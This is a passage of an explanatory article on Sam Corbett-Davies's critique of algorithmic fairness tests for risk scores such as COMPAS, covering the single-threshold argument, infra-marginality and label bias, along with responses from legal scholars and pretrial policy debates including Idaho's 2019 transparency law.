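# Sam Corbett-Davies's critique of algorithmic fairness measures: its influence on law and policy, and its critics

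## The argument of 2016 to 2018: one risk threshold for everyone

Courts, banks and welfare agencies use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, default on a loan or suffer harm, and base their decisions partly on these estimates. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such decisions treat groups, usually defined by race or sex, equitably. Much of the early work in the field consisted of proposing mathematical tests that a fair algorithm should pass.

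As a doctoral student at Stanford University, the computer scientist Sam Corbett-Davies co-wrote several papers arguing that the most popular of these tests are poor guides to fair decisions. He also studied racial bias in policing and co-wrote *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues, 2017), which covers over 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 US states.

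Corbett-Davies's alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as the data allow, then hold everyone to the same cut-off. He and his coauthors arrived at it through a public dispute over one risk score.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

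ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them to court and jail records, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The false positive rate, meaning the share of defendants who did not reoffend but had received a medium or high score, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). White defendants who reoffended were more likely to have received a low score (48%) than Black defendants who reoffended (28%).

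Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge. The company objected that these statistics took no account of base rates, the share of each group that goes on to reoffend, and that the score was equally accurate for both races. Its defense came down to the meaning of a score: Black and white defendants with equal scores reoffended about equally often. ProPublica's own tables point the same way, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores did reoffend. (The exact percentages call for some caution. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the files that ProPublica had built for the two-year analysis, which many later fairness studies reuse.)

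In October 2016, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and two colleagues published *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* in the Washington Post. They reanalyzed data on about 5,000 of the Broward defendants and found that both sides had their facts roughly right. At a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. But among those who did not reoffend, 42% of Black and 22% of white defendants had a medium or high score. They argued that similar reoffending rates at the same score, together with a higher overall reoffending rate among Black defendants (52% against 39%), guarantee this gap among those who did not reoffend.

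An invented example shows why. Suppose that in two groups of 300 defendants, 60% of people rated higher-risk reoffend, as do 30% of those rated lower-risk. In the first group, half of all defendants reoffend, so 200 must be rated higher-risk and 100 lower-risk. In the second, 40% reoffend, so 100 must be rated higher-risk and 200 lower-risk. Of the 150 people in the first group who do not reoffend, 80 are rated higher-risk, a false positive rate of 53%. In the second group, 40 of the 180 who do not reoffend are rated higher-risk, a rate of 22%. The score meets Northpointe's standard but still produces the kind of gap ProPublica found. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) traced the COMPAS error gaps to the same cause, a difference in reoffending rates between groups, that month.

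The four academics' view of a fair score was closer to Northpointe's. They thought that giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants to equalize error rates would violate equal treatment. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not conclude that COMPAS was fair. Northpointe kept the algorithm secret, so outsiders could not check it fully, and rearrest may be a biased measure of crime if police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily. They also thought the gap in error rates should not be dismissed as a mathematical result, and wrote that it gave officials a reason to look for other policies, such as ending money bail and using electronic monitoring.

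### Three tests and why they collide

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, later sorted the competing standards into three families. Anti-classification requires that decisions not use protected traits such as race or sex, so that two people who differ only in those traits receive the same decision. Classification parity requires that some measure of the decisions or their errors be equal across groups. The false positive rate that ProPublica compared is one such measure, and the plain share of people detained is another. Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. (When a score has only two categories, calibration amounts to equal predictive values, the property that Northpointe defended in its technical report.)

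When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated score will generally put a larger share of the higher-rate group above the cut-off, which produces unequal error rates. Equalizing those rates means setting a different cut-off for each group, which anti-classification forbids.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a version of this result. Except in special cases, no calibrated risk score can have the same average across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who don't. Many readers saw this as a tragic choice between two good things. Corbett-Davies and Goel considered the tests flawed, so they saw no great loss in being unable to satisfy them all at once.

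### From utility to a single threshold

The case for that view starts with *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017). The legal scholar Aziz Huq wrote it with the four people who had written the newspaper analysis. They asked what a pretrial rule is meant to achieve and how much of that would be lost by meeting each fairness test, rather than choosing among the tests.

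Let X stand for everything the court can observe about a defendant, and let d(X) be the chance that the rule detains that person. Let Y equal 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime when released, and 0 otherwise. Detention has social and economic costs, and the constant c expresses them in units of crime prevented, so that c = 0.5 means one prevented crime is worth two detentions. The immediate utility of a rule is the crime it prevents minus the cost of the detention it imposes, averaged over all defendants:

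u = E[Y·d(X)] − c·E[d(X)]

Nobody knows Y at the time of the decision. What the court can have is p, the probability that Y equals 1 given X. Putting p in place of Y leaves the average unchanged, and the two terms combine:

u = E[d(X)(p − c)]

Each defendant thus adds d(X)(p − c) to the total. Detaining a defendant (d(X) = 1) raises utility if p is above c and lowers it if p is below c, while releasing them (d(X) = 0) adds nothing. Utility is therefore highest when the rule detains everyone whose p is at least c and releases everyone else, with the same cut-off for every group.

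The proof is short because most of the result follows from the definition. The definition treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally bad, and it leaves out long-term effects, an omission that critics later raised. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say they could relax the first two assumptions without changing the formal results much.

Now suppose policymakers insist on detaining the same share of each group. The best rule then detains the riskiest members of each group. Since the groups have different distributions of risk, their cut-offs will almost always differ.

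Under a requirement of equal false positive rates, the best rule also sets a risk threshold within each group, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose a rule detains some lower-risk people in a group while releasing some higher-risk ones. The lower-risk detainees are more likely to be people who would not have committed a violent crime, so each one released reduces false positives by more than each higher-risk person detained adds to them. The court can therefore release lower-risk people and detain a larger number of higher-risk people without changing the false positive rate. The net increase in detainees consists of people who would have committed a violent crime, so utility rises. This kind of improvement is possible unless the rule already applies a threshold within each group.

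Under either constraint, a court might detain white defendants whose risk is at least 10% but Black defendants only if their risk is at least 20%. It would then release a Black defendant with a 15% risk and jail a white defendant with the same risk. In their 2017 paper, Corbett-Davies and his coauthors thought that US courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard of constitutional review, to such a rule.

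### What each rule costs in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the data that ProPublica had compiled to measure whether the theoretical loss was large enough to matter in practice. Their sample had 3,377 Black and white defendants, and the outcome was arrest for a violent crime within two years. They fitted their own risk model, a regularized logistic regression that used every available feature except race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.) Adding race to the model did not improve its AUC.

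Each rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. For each fairness constraint, the researchers searched for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while satisfying it, and compared the results with those of a single threshold. They averaged their results over 100 random splits of the data, fitting on 70% and measuring on the rest.

| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
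|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, a higher-risk person goes free for every lower-risk person a constraint puts in jail. The third constraint, conditional parity, is the mildest, but its effect depends heavily on what counts as a legitimate reason for treating people differently. The researchers allowed only prior convictions. If they had allowed every variable, the constraint would have had no effect.

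These increases are relative, and the absolute numbers are modest. Corbett-Davies and Goel put violent reoffending in the Broward data at 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants, which implies somewhat under 600 violent reoffenders in the sample. A 9% increase in violent reoffending among those released under the rule can therefore mean about fifty people at most. The outcome measured is also arrest over two years, not crime committed before trial, so the figures are better evidence that a trade-off exists than of its size in a working court.

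The single threshold also has a drawback, which the 2017 paper reports in a section titled "The cost of public safety". Detaining the riskiest 30% meant detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rule detained 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. That gap is proportionally wider than the one ProPublica had objected to. A larger share of Black defendants had high estimated risk, partly because they more often had prior arrests, and changing the threshold does not change those estimates.

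Corbett-Davies and colleagues noted that policymakers still had ways to reduce the disparity while keeping a common threshold. A county could collect better data, raise the threshold for detention so that fewer people of any race are wrongly jailed, or replace jail with community supervision so that a mistake does less harm.

### Infra-marginality

The deeper claim, which comes from work on police searches, is that a gap in error rates is weak evidence of whether anyone was held to a different standard. Economists had long used Gary Becker's outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed across groups. If searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the test suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

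*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how the outcome test can fail. In its example, white drivers come in two easily distinguishable types, one with a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the other with a 75% chance. Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Their searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and their searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, so the error rates among those searched are 25% and 50%. Any common threshold above 1% and up to 50% gives the same figures. Under the outcome test, the lower success rate for Black drivers would indicate discrimination against them, even though officers applied the same threshold to both groups.

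False positive rates, here the share of drivers carrying nothing who are searched, behave the same way. If half the drivers in each group belong to the riskier type, officers applying one threshold search about 20% of the white drivers who carry nothing and about 34% of the Black drivers who carry nothing. Discrimination concerns decisions at the margin, where an officer or a judge is barely willing to act, but error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin. This problem is called infra-marginality. It can arise even when base rates are equal. The 2017 paper simulates two groups with the same average risk, and the group with more people at the high end has higher detention and false positive rates.

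The error can also run in the opposite direction and hide real bias. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics. In both, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. Red drivers face the lower threshold in one situation (30% against 35%), and blue drivers do in the other (25% against 30%). Comparing search rates or success rates cannot distinguish the two. The researchers therefore built a statistical model to estimate the thresholds, applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and found that the outcome test could also mislead on real data. Statisticians have continued to work on the problem, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes several attempts to make outcome tests more reliable.

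A human officer's threshold has to be inferred, but anyone who has an algorithm's rule can see its threshold directly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore find it odd that fairness researchers kept judging algorithms by the indirect statistics.

### The 2018 paper: each test can mislead

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) widened this into a critique of all three families of test, making the argument in general form for the first time. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) published a rewritten version in a journal under the same main title.

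Corbett-Davies and Goel use the example of women to argue against anti-classification. Women in many places reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, against more than 60% of the men, and a woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five. ProPublica had noticed the same pattern and reported that Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use. A court that relies on the sex-blind score detains some women whom it would release if it knew their true risk. Wisconsin uses sex-specific tools for this reason. This is the easiest of the paper's arguments to accept because it rests on observed outcomes and a remedy already in use. It applies to race only where race adds predictive information, which it did not in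 the 2017 paper's model.

Their case against classification parity adds two thought experiments to the infra-marginality argument. In one, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls because their scores are made less accurate. If high-risk and low-risk people are all given their average score, fewer of them will score above the cut-off. In the Broward data, with a threshold of 25%, the Black and white rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guesswork, with an AUC of 0.57 instead of about 0.7. The people still in jail at that point would be there by bad luck rather than because they were the most dangerous.

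Suppose that prosecutors begin charging Black residents with minor drug offenses, and that courts release them all because they pose little risk of violence. If 30 of 100 harmless Black defendants were in jail before, and 50 more harmless people are then charged and released, the false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, even though the same 30 people are still in jail and 50 more face criminal charges.

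Calibration fares better because any usable score should have it, but it is weak protection against someone who wants to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores loan applicants by zip code alone. Within each zip code, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated. If Black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including those whose income and credit history would have qualified them. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighborhood.

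The 2017 paper had already described the reverse case, for bail. In its example, 20% of defendants of each race would reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose estimated risk is 30% or higher. The designer sorts Black defendants carefully into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but labels every white defendant 20%. The scores are calibrated because each label matches the average risk of the people who receive it. Yet under the same threshold, some Black defendants are jailed and no white defendants are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that any organization had done this on purpose, but carelessness about which data to include can have the same effect, and they had themselves improved on COMPAS with a standard model. The fairness of a common threshold therefore depends on the risk estimates, and outsiders need to inspect how the designer made them.

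In the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that even good estimates may predict the wrong thing, since police records show arrests, not crimes. They also name cases in which a single threshold is the wrong rule. A lender might set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth over time, and a university might do so because a diverse class benefits all its students. Bail could be another case if detaining a Black defendant harms society more than detaining a white one, because maximizing utility would then require separate thresholds. For this possibility they cite their former coauthor Huq (2019), who wants criminal justice algorithms judged by their long-term effects on racial stratification.

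## From 2017: Aziz Huq, other legal scholars and pretrial policy

Aziz Huq, the legal scholar among the 2017 paper's five authors, brought its argument to law reviews and changed its conclusion for one class of crimes. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) asks how to judge the racial effects of algorithms in policing, bail and sentencing. He thanks Corbett-Davies, Goel and their later coauthor Ravi Shroff for explaining the statistics to him in several conversations. He also relies on the 2017 proof for the claim that a single risk threshold does best when only immediate costs and benefits count. Corbett-Davies and Goel thank Huq in their 2018 paper.

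### Huq's case against counting false positives

Northpointe counted false positives as a share of people with high scores, while ProPublica counted them as a share of people who did not reoffend. Huq gives four reasons for rejecting both rates as measures of racial equity.

One is timing, because a judge sets bail before anyone can know what the defendant would do if released. A test that separates harmless detainees from dangerous ones therefore uses information the judge did not have. If the rule otherwise protects the public while imposing the smallest burden, Huq does not see why the unknown distribution of mistakes should count against it.

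He also points out that American law tolerates many false positives. Police may stop a person in the street on reasonable suspicion, a much lower standard than probable cause, and the federal bail standard leaves wide room for error. Huq doubts that a legal system that accepts so many errors has grounds to object to small differences in how they are distributed. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because a state may be entitled to impose a burden and still have a duty to spread it fairly.

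His third reason, which comes from the 2017 paper, is that a single threshold generally produces unequal error rates, so a court has to accept either unequal error rates or unequal thresholds. Pointing out one inequality does not show that the other is better.

Huq's last reason, which he considers the most important, is that detention harms families and neighborhoods even when the prediction was right. A child loses a parent to jail whether or not that parent would have committed a crime, and every visible arrest can reinforce the public's association of Black people with crime. Someone concerned about racial hierarchy should therefore weigh the harms and benefits of all detentions, including the correct ones.

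### A higher threshold for minor crimes

Huq departs from his coauthors because of that last reason. His test is whether coercion brings the minority group as a whole more benefit than harm. For murder, rape or armed robbery, he thinks the wider harm of detention is tiny compared with the harm it prevents. In those cases, a single threshold set at the right level serves both racial equity and the general welfare. He suspects most places set it too low, because existing tools estimate the benefits of detention without measuring its harms. Reducing the total amount of coercion may therefore be the first task.

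For minor offenses, however, the wider harm can be as large as the immediate benefit, and Huq argues that this harm is substantially larger for Black families and neighborhoods. On this view, detaining a Black defendant has to prevent more crime to justify the harm it does, so the threshold for Black defendants should be higher.

The 2017 paper's formula gives every detention the same cost c, but it can express this if c can vary by race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 0.3 for a white defendant and that wider harm adds 0.1 for a Black defendant. Utility is then highest with a threshold of 30% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants. The proof still works, but it no longer supports a single threshold. Huq's argument implies a higher threshold for Black defendants but doesn't establish how much higher, because he calls measuring the wider harm a massive task.

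Huq expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to a rule that sets different thresholds by race. The rule would be in "serious constitutional jeopardy" even if it both reduced racial stratification and maximized social welfare, and he criticizes equal protection doctrine for this. He also mentions that a rule could avoid the problem by varying the threshold by social and economic position instead of race.

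### Mayson: the trouble lies in prediction

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Sandra Mayson agrees with Corbett-Davies and his coauthors that adjusting an algorithm to equalize its outputs is a poor remedy. She calls that strategy, along with removing inputs that correlate with race and rejecting algorithms altogether, "at best superficial and at worst counterproductive".

She explains that all prediction projects the past into the future. If police arrested Black people more often in the years that the data cover, an accurate forecast of arrests will assign Black people higher risk. A judge who forecasts from experience does the same thing less visibly. Forcing the outputs to be equal means ranking people within their racial group instead of estimating each person's risk, and it does not change the conditions that produced the difference.

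Mayson draws a stricter conclusion about bad data than Corbett-Davies and Goel do. They recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which seem less distorted by race than drug arrests. She argues that if no data fairly represent serious crime, the state has no basis for predicting it and cannot use the prediction to justify coercion. She adds that the state may not predict "any arrest" instead because arrests are easier to count.

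Where the data are sound, Mayson would change the response to risk. A high score could lead to help instead of jail, which would make a racial gap in scores less harmful and might, in time, reduce the risk itself. She describes her proposals and Huq's as possibly complementary, since he is concerned with how the state distributes coercion and she with how it assesses risk. They are compatible because Huq's second threshold changes the decision without changing the risk estimate.

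### Hellman: unequal errors as a warning

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives error rates a larger role. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she separates belief from action. If a score of seven indicates the same risk for Black and white defendants, a court knows what to believe about a defendant who scores seven. In her view, fairness mostly concerns what the court then does, so she looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives.

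Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal trials do the opposite, following the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. A court that applied the airport standard to Black defendants and Blackstone's to white defendants would discriminate. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, and calls equality in this ratio "error ratio parity". In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and about 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%).

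She then concedes, citing the 2018 paper, that the ratio can differ between groups even when the court holds everyone to the same standard, so an unequal ratio does not prove unfairness.

Hellman still thinks it creates a duty to investigate, especially where the group has suffered discrimination. The data may be wrong, as when arrests reflect where police patrol, so a large gap in errors is a reason to spend money on better data. Using accurate data may also compound an old injustice. She imagines a parole board that learns, correctly, that victims of child abuse reoffend more often. If the board keeps them in prison longer for that reason, it adds to the wrong already done to them.

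The ratio is a flawed warning signal because, as Hellman concedes, it can be unequal even when the data are perfect, so it cannot distinguish good data from bad. The COMPAS gap is suspicious because of the history of American policing, which one could know without computing any error rate. Hellman answers that the gap shows how base-rate differences affect real people, and so how much is at stake if the data are wrong. Corbett-Davies and his coauthors made a similar point in 2016, when they called the gap a reason to look for other policies. Her point about accurate data is harder for them to reconcile with their position, because a better risk estimate does not help a person whose high risk results from mistreatment.

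She also disputes Huq's test, using an invented exam:

| | Prepared, grade A | Prepared, grade C | Unprepared, grade A | Unprepared, grade C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Men | 16 | 22 | 5 | 57 |

An A is about equally reliable for both sexes (75% and 76% of those who get one are prepared), and so is a C. But 22 of the 38 prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of the 66 prepared women. Suppose the mistake helps unprepared men who never took the exam, because they face less competition for jobs that mostly go to men. Hellman thinks nobody would accept that this makes up for the unfairness to the men who took it. By the same reasoning, safer streets for other Black residents cannot make up for unfair treatment of Black defendants.

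The example is persuasive about the people who receive scores. But Huq asks whether a policy deepens racial hierarchy, and a legislature deciding whether to adopt a tool has reason to ask that too. His test, however, depends on the benefits of preventing crime staying mostly within the group. Hellman cites federal figures for 2012 to 2015 in which offender and victim were of the same race in only 51% of violent victimizations, though the share is much higher for murder. If much of the benefit goes to other groups, the best threshold for Black residents may differ from the best one for society as a whole, which would weaken Huq's claim that equity and efficiency coincide.

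### Race and sex inside the model

A separate legal question is whether a designer may use race or sex to make the estimates more accurate while keeping one threshold for everyone. The 2017 paper noted that housing instability might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, but that including race raised legal complications, so designers commonly drop features like housing instability altogether. Hellman thinks that designers are too cautious. She argues that an algorithm that uses race only to decide which other facts are informative does not, or does not clearly, treat people differently because of race in the sense that triggers strict scrutiny. Her argument supports the 2018 paper's case against anti-classification, though adding race did not make the 2017 paper's Broward County model more accurate.

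The Wisconsin Supreme Court had already accepted similar reasoning about sex in State v. Loomis (2016). Eric Loomis, whose sentencing involved a COMPAS score, objected that the score took account of his being male. The court replied that including sex made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in choosing the sentence. It allowed the use of such scores with warnings about their limits. The ruling came before any of Corbett-Davies's papers on COMPAS, so they did not influence it. The court decided a due process claim and left open whether sex-specific scores violate equal protection.

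Race-specific thresholds have become harder to defend since Huq wrote. He compared his proposal to affirmative action, which the US Supreme Court had upheld at the University of Texas in 2016, and Corbett-Davies and Goel used the same case to show that the law sometimes permits racial classification. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, finding the universities' diversity goals too vague to satisfy strict scrutiny. Huq's appeal to the wider social harm of detention would probably meet the same objection, particularly while nobody has measured that harm. The ruling did not address race as an input to a risk estimate, so Hellman's distinction still stands, although the Court is now less receptive.

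Disparate impact law forbids only unjustified disparities, whatever the employer's motive. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement kept out many Black workers and had little to do with the job. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat the doctrine as the legal counterpart of their own idea of discrimination. They consider a gap in detention rates acceptable if it follows from accurate estimates and a sensible threshold, and suspect if it follows from a carelessly built model.

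The doctrine never applied much to bail, since it rests mostly on employment and housing statutes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing it as far as the law allows, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for funding recipients, which include police departments and courts. The order treats the doctrine as a source of pressure for racial balancing. Both the order and Corbett-Davies's work reject unequal outcomes alone as proof of discrimination, but the order also weakens the federal rule that would require an agency to justify a badly built risk model. State laws remain, and some, such as those of Illinois and California, are broader than the federal statutes.

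### The public case for pretrial tools

In 2017 many people who wanted fewer defendants in jail supported risk assessment. Senators Kamala Harris and Rand Paul introduced a bill to replace money bail with risk assessment. Green (2018) quotes a statement from several criminal defense organizations that concerns about racial bias should not deter the use of pretrial tools.

Corbett-Davies joined this debate in December 2017 with a New York Times op-ed written with Goel and González-Bailón, *Even Imperfect Algorithms Can Improve the Criminal Justice System*. It compared algorithms with the judges they would advise. The strictest judges in New York City were more than twice as likely to demand bail as the most lenient. When randomly chosen agencies in Virginia began using a risk score, nearly twice as many defendants were released before trial, with no increase in pretrial crime. The op-ed also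 said that algorithmic tools contributed to a 16% fall in New Jersey's pretrial jail population.

A year later, the same two Stanford researchers were more careful in *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018). They described defendants in the Virginia experiment as 60% more likely to be released. They warned that judges may ignore a tool's advice, and that places often restrict money bail when they adopt a tool, which makes it hard to tell what the tool achieved. They estimated that a rule using only age and missed court dates would let judges demand bail from 30% fewer defendants without more missed appearances, but this assumes that judges follow the rule.

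The essay repeated for a general audience that unequal error rates do not show bias. It recommended using sex-specific tools, predicting outcomes that police practice does not distort, and being open enough for outsiders to see how a tool works. Missed court dates are the clearest example of an outcome that policing does not distort, because the court observes every one. The two researchers also questioned whether a high score should lead to money bail when a text message or a travel voucher might get the person to court.

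### Idaho's bill

A few months after that essay, Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned pretrial risk algorithms until someone had shown them to be "free of bias". The bill defined this as predicting "successfully at the same rate" for protected classes and everyone else, with the rate of error "balanced" between them. Its sponsor, the Republican representative Greg Chaney, defended it in terms close to ProPublica's. He told Public News Service, for *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019), that some programs overpredicted crime by African Americans and made far fewer errors with white defendants.

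The bill's wording is loose. If predicting successfully at the same rate means that a high score must be equally reliable in each group, the bill would have required tools to meet both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's. No imperfect tool can generally meet both when base rates differ, so the bill would have effectively banned most tools. If the phrase means only overall accuracy, a county could have complied, but perhaps by using different thresholds or less accurate scores.

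Chaney himself moved the *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which deleted the test and put transparency rules in its place. The House passed the amended bill 66 to 2, and the Senate passed it unanimously after small changes. According to the Idaho Legislature's official history of the bill, the governor signed it on March 28, 2019, and it took effect on July 1.

The enacted text, *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), opens the data and records behind a pretrial tool to public inspection, auditing and testing, but it contains no test of bias. A defendant may review the calculations behind their own score if a court has considered it, and no builder or user of the tool may claim trade secret protection to withhold the material in a lawsuit.

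Chaney (2019) explains the change in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*. He recalls that the strongest resistance came once it emerged that the tools could not be shown to be free of bias, which meant the bill would have eliminated them. He did not want that, because he hoped further research could produce better tools. But he told MuckRock, for *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* (2019), that he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones. MuckRock also reports that opponents feared strict rules on bias would block efforts to reduce jail populations.

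None of this is evidence that Corbett-Davies's work influenced the amendment. Chaney credits the legal scholars Rebecca Wexler, for her work on trade secrets, and Megan Stevenson, for hers on the disappointing results of risk assessment in Kentucky, along with a coalition of civil rights groups. He does not mention Corbett-Davies or the argument about infra-marginality. The law does match Corbett-Davies and Goel's call for openness, but many people who disagreed with them about error rates had called for the same thing.

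Counties kept using the tools. KTVB's *Predicting risk* describes the one in Ada County, which scored defendants from 0 to 14 by adding up points from eight questions. That November, officials replaced it with a revised version that considers whether defendants had a job when arrested instead of their work over the previous two years. Under the new law, outsiders can check how such a change affects different groups.

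### Support falls away

In July 2019, 27 researchers from universities including Harvard, Princeton and MIT signed a statement of concern about pretrial risk assessment. KTVB reports that they objected that the tools are trained on records of arrests, charges and convictions, which are not a neutral measure of crime because the justice system treats Black and Latino people more harshly for the same conduct. Two Duke University professors and one from North Carolina State University replied that this was no reason to discard the tools immediately. They wrote that forecasts over short periods are very uncertain, but that forecasts over longer periods are less so and can still help identify who is at higher risk.

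Corbett-Davies and Goel had already accepted the objection about arrest records, but they thought that carefully choosing which outcome to predict could reduce the problem enough to leave a useful tool. That defense is strongest when the tool predicts missed court dates. For violent crime, it depends on evidence that arrests track offending about equally well across races.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, long one of the leading advocates of these tools, took the opposite view and withdrew its support in February 2020. It argued that the tools' data reflect structural racism, however well the designers do their work.

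## From 2018 to 2023: three criticisms and the replies in the journal version

Three criticisms bear directly on the 2018 paper. The first is that arrest data are biased, a worry that had already led pretrial tools to lose much of their support. The second is that accurate scores pass on the effects of past injustice, and the third is that the paper's notion of utility leaves out too much. Corbett-Davies and Goel had conceded part of each in 2018. When they rewrote the paper for a journal in 2023, with Johann Gaebler, Hamed Nilforoshan and Ravi Shroff, they also changed their main recommendation. They had originally thought it often preferable to treat similarly risky people similarly, but now they asked designers to compare the consequences of different policies in each setting, a comparison that may or may not lead to a single threshold.

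### Arrests are not crimes

Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two groups would commit a crime if released. Police make an arrest for half of the offenses in the first group and three quarters of those in the second, perhaps because they patrol its neighborhoods more heavily. A model trained on arrests will estimate the risk at 10% in the first group and 15% in the second. If nothing else distinguishes the defendants, a court that detains everyone above 12% will jail everyone in the second group and no one in the first, although the two groups are equally dangerous.

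An auditor who checks calibration will find nothing wrong, because 15% of the people with a score of 15% are arrested, as are 10% of those with a score of 10%. But the check relies on the same arrest records that skewed the model's scores. The alarming false positive rates of 100% and 0% would be the same if the second group really did commit more crime, so the auditor can't tell the two situations apart using only the scores and arrest records.

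Mayson and the researchers who signed the 2019 statement aimed this objection at pretrial tools in general, not at the 2018 paper. There, Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves called label bias, the mismatch between the true outcome and the recorded one, "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They thought errors in a model's inputs were easier to handle. If Black defendants have more drug arrests than white defendants who sold drugs equally often, a model that includes race can learn to give those arrests less weight. But it can learn this only if the outcome it is trained to predict is recorded accurately, and designers usually leave race out.

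Nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if free, either. The two authors suggested addressing this problem by using the inconsistency of judges, who release some defendants and detain others much like them.

Both versions cite two studies to support their advice to predict violent arrests. Skeem and Lowenkamp noted that the racial makeup of people arrested for violence matches what victims report about offenders and what people report about their own offending. D'Alessio and Stolzenberg found white offenders somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. The 2018 version concludes that violent arrests "may not in fact suffer from substantial racial bias", while the 2023 version says only that they may suffer from less of it.

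The weaker wording is right, because matching totals do not guarantee fair scores for individuals. For example, police might make an arrest for half of all violent crimes by white offenders. For violent crimes by Black offenders, the figure might be 75% in heavily policed districts and 25% elsewhere. If those crimes are split evenly between the two areas, arrests follow half of the crimes by each race and the totals match. A model that uses location or past arrests will still overstate the risk of Black defendants from the heavily policed districts. The finding on robbery and assault is itself evidence of bias, but a bias that would make white defendants look riskier than they are. The defense also covers only tools built as Corbett-Davies and his co-authors recommend. They acknowledge that many existing tools predict any new arrest or conviction, including for drugs, where the evidence of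 racial bias is much stronger.

Label bias also undermines Corbett-Davies and Goel's 2018 advice to guard against redlining by considering all available data. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show that extra data can make a score better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

In a hypothetical example, two defendants have three past arrests each. The first lives where police make an arrest for 75% of offenses, so three arrests suggest about four offenses. The second lives where police make an arrest for 50% of offenses, which suggests about six. Past conduct is an imperfect guide to the future, so their future offenses might fall halfway between these estimates and the average of five, at 4.5 and 5.5. The first defendant would then commit fewer crimes but face more arrests, about 3.4 against 2.8. A model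 that predicts arrests and includes the neighborhood would wrongly rank the first defendant as the higher risk for crime. Without the neighborhood, it would give both the same score, which is closer to the truth.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version, which assumes that the prediction is linear in the feature being considered. A designer should drop the feature if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If the record differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, more data helps as usual.

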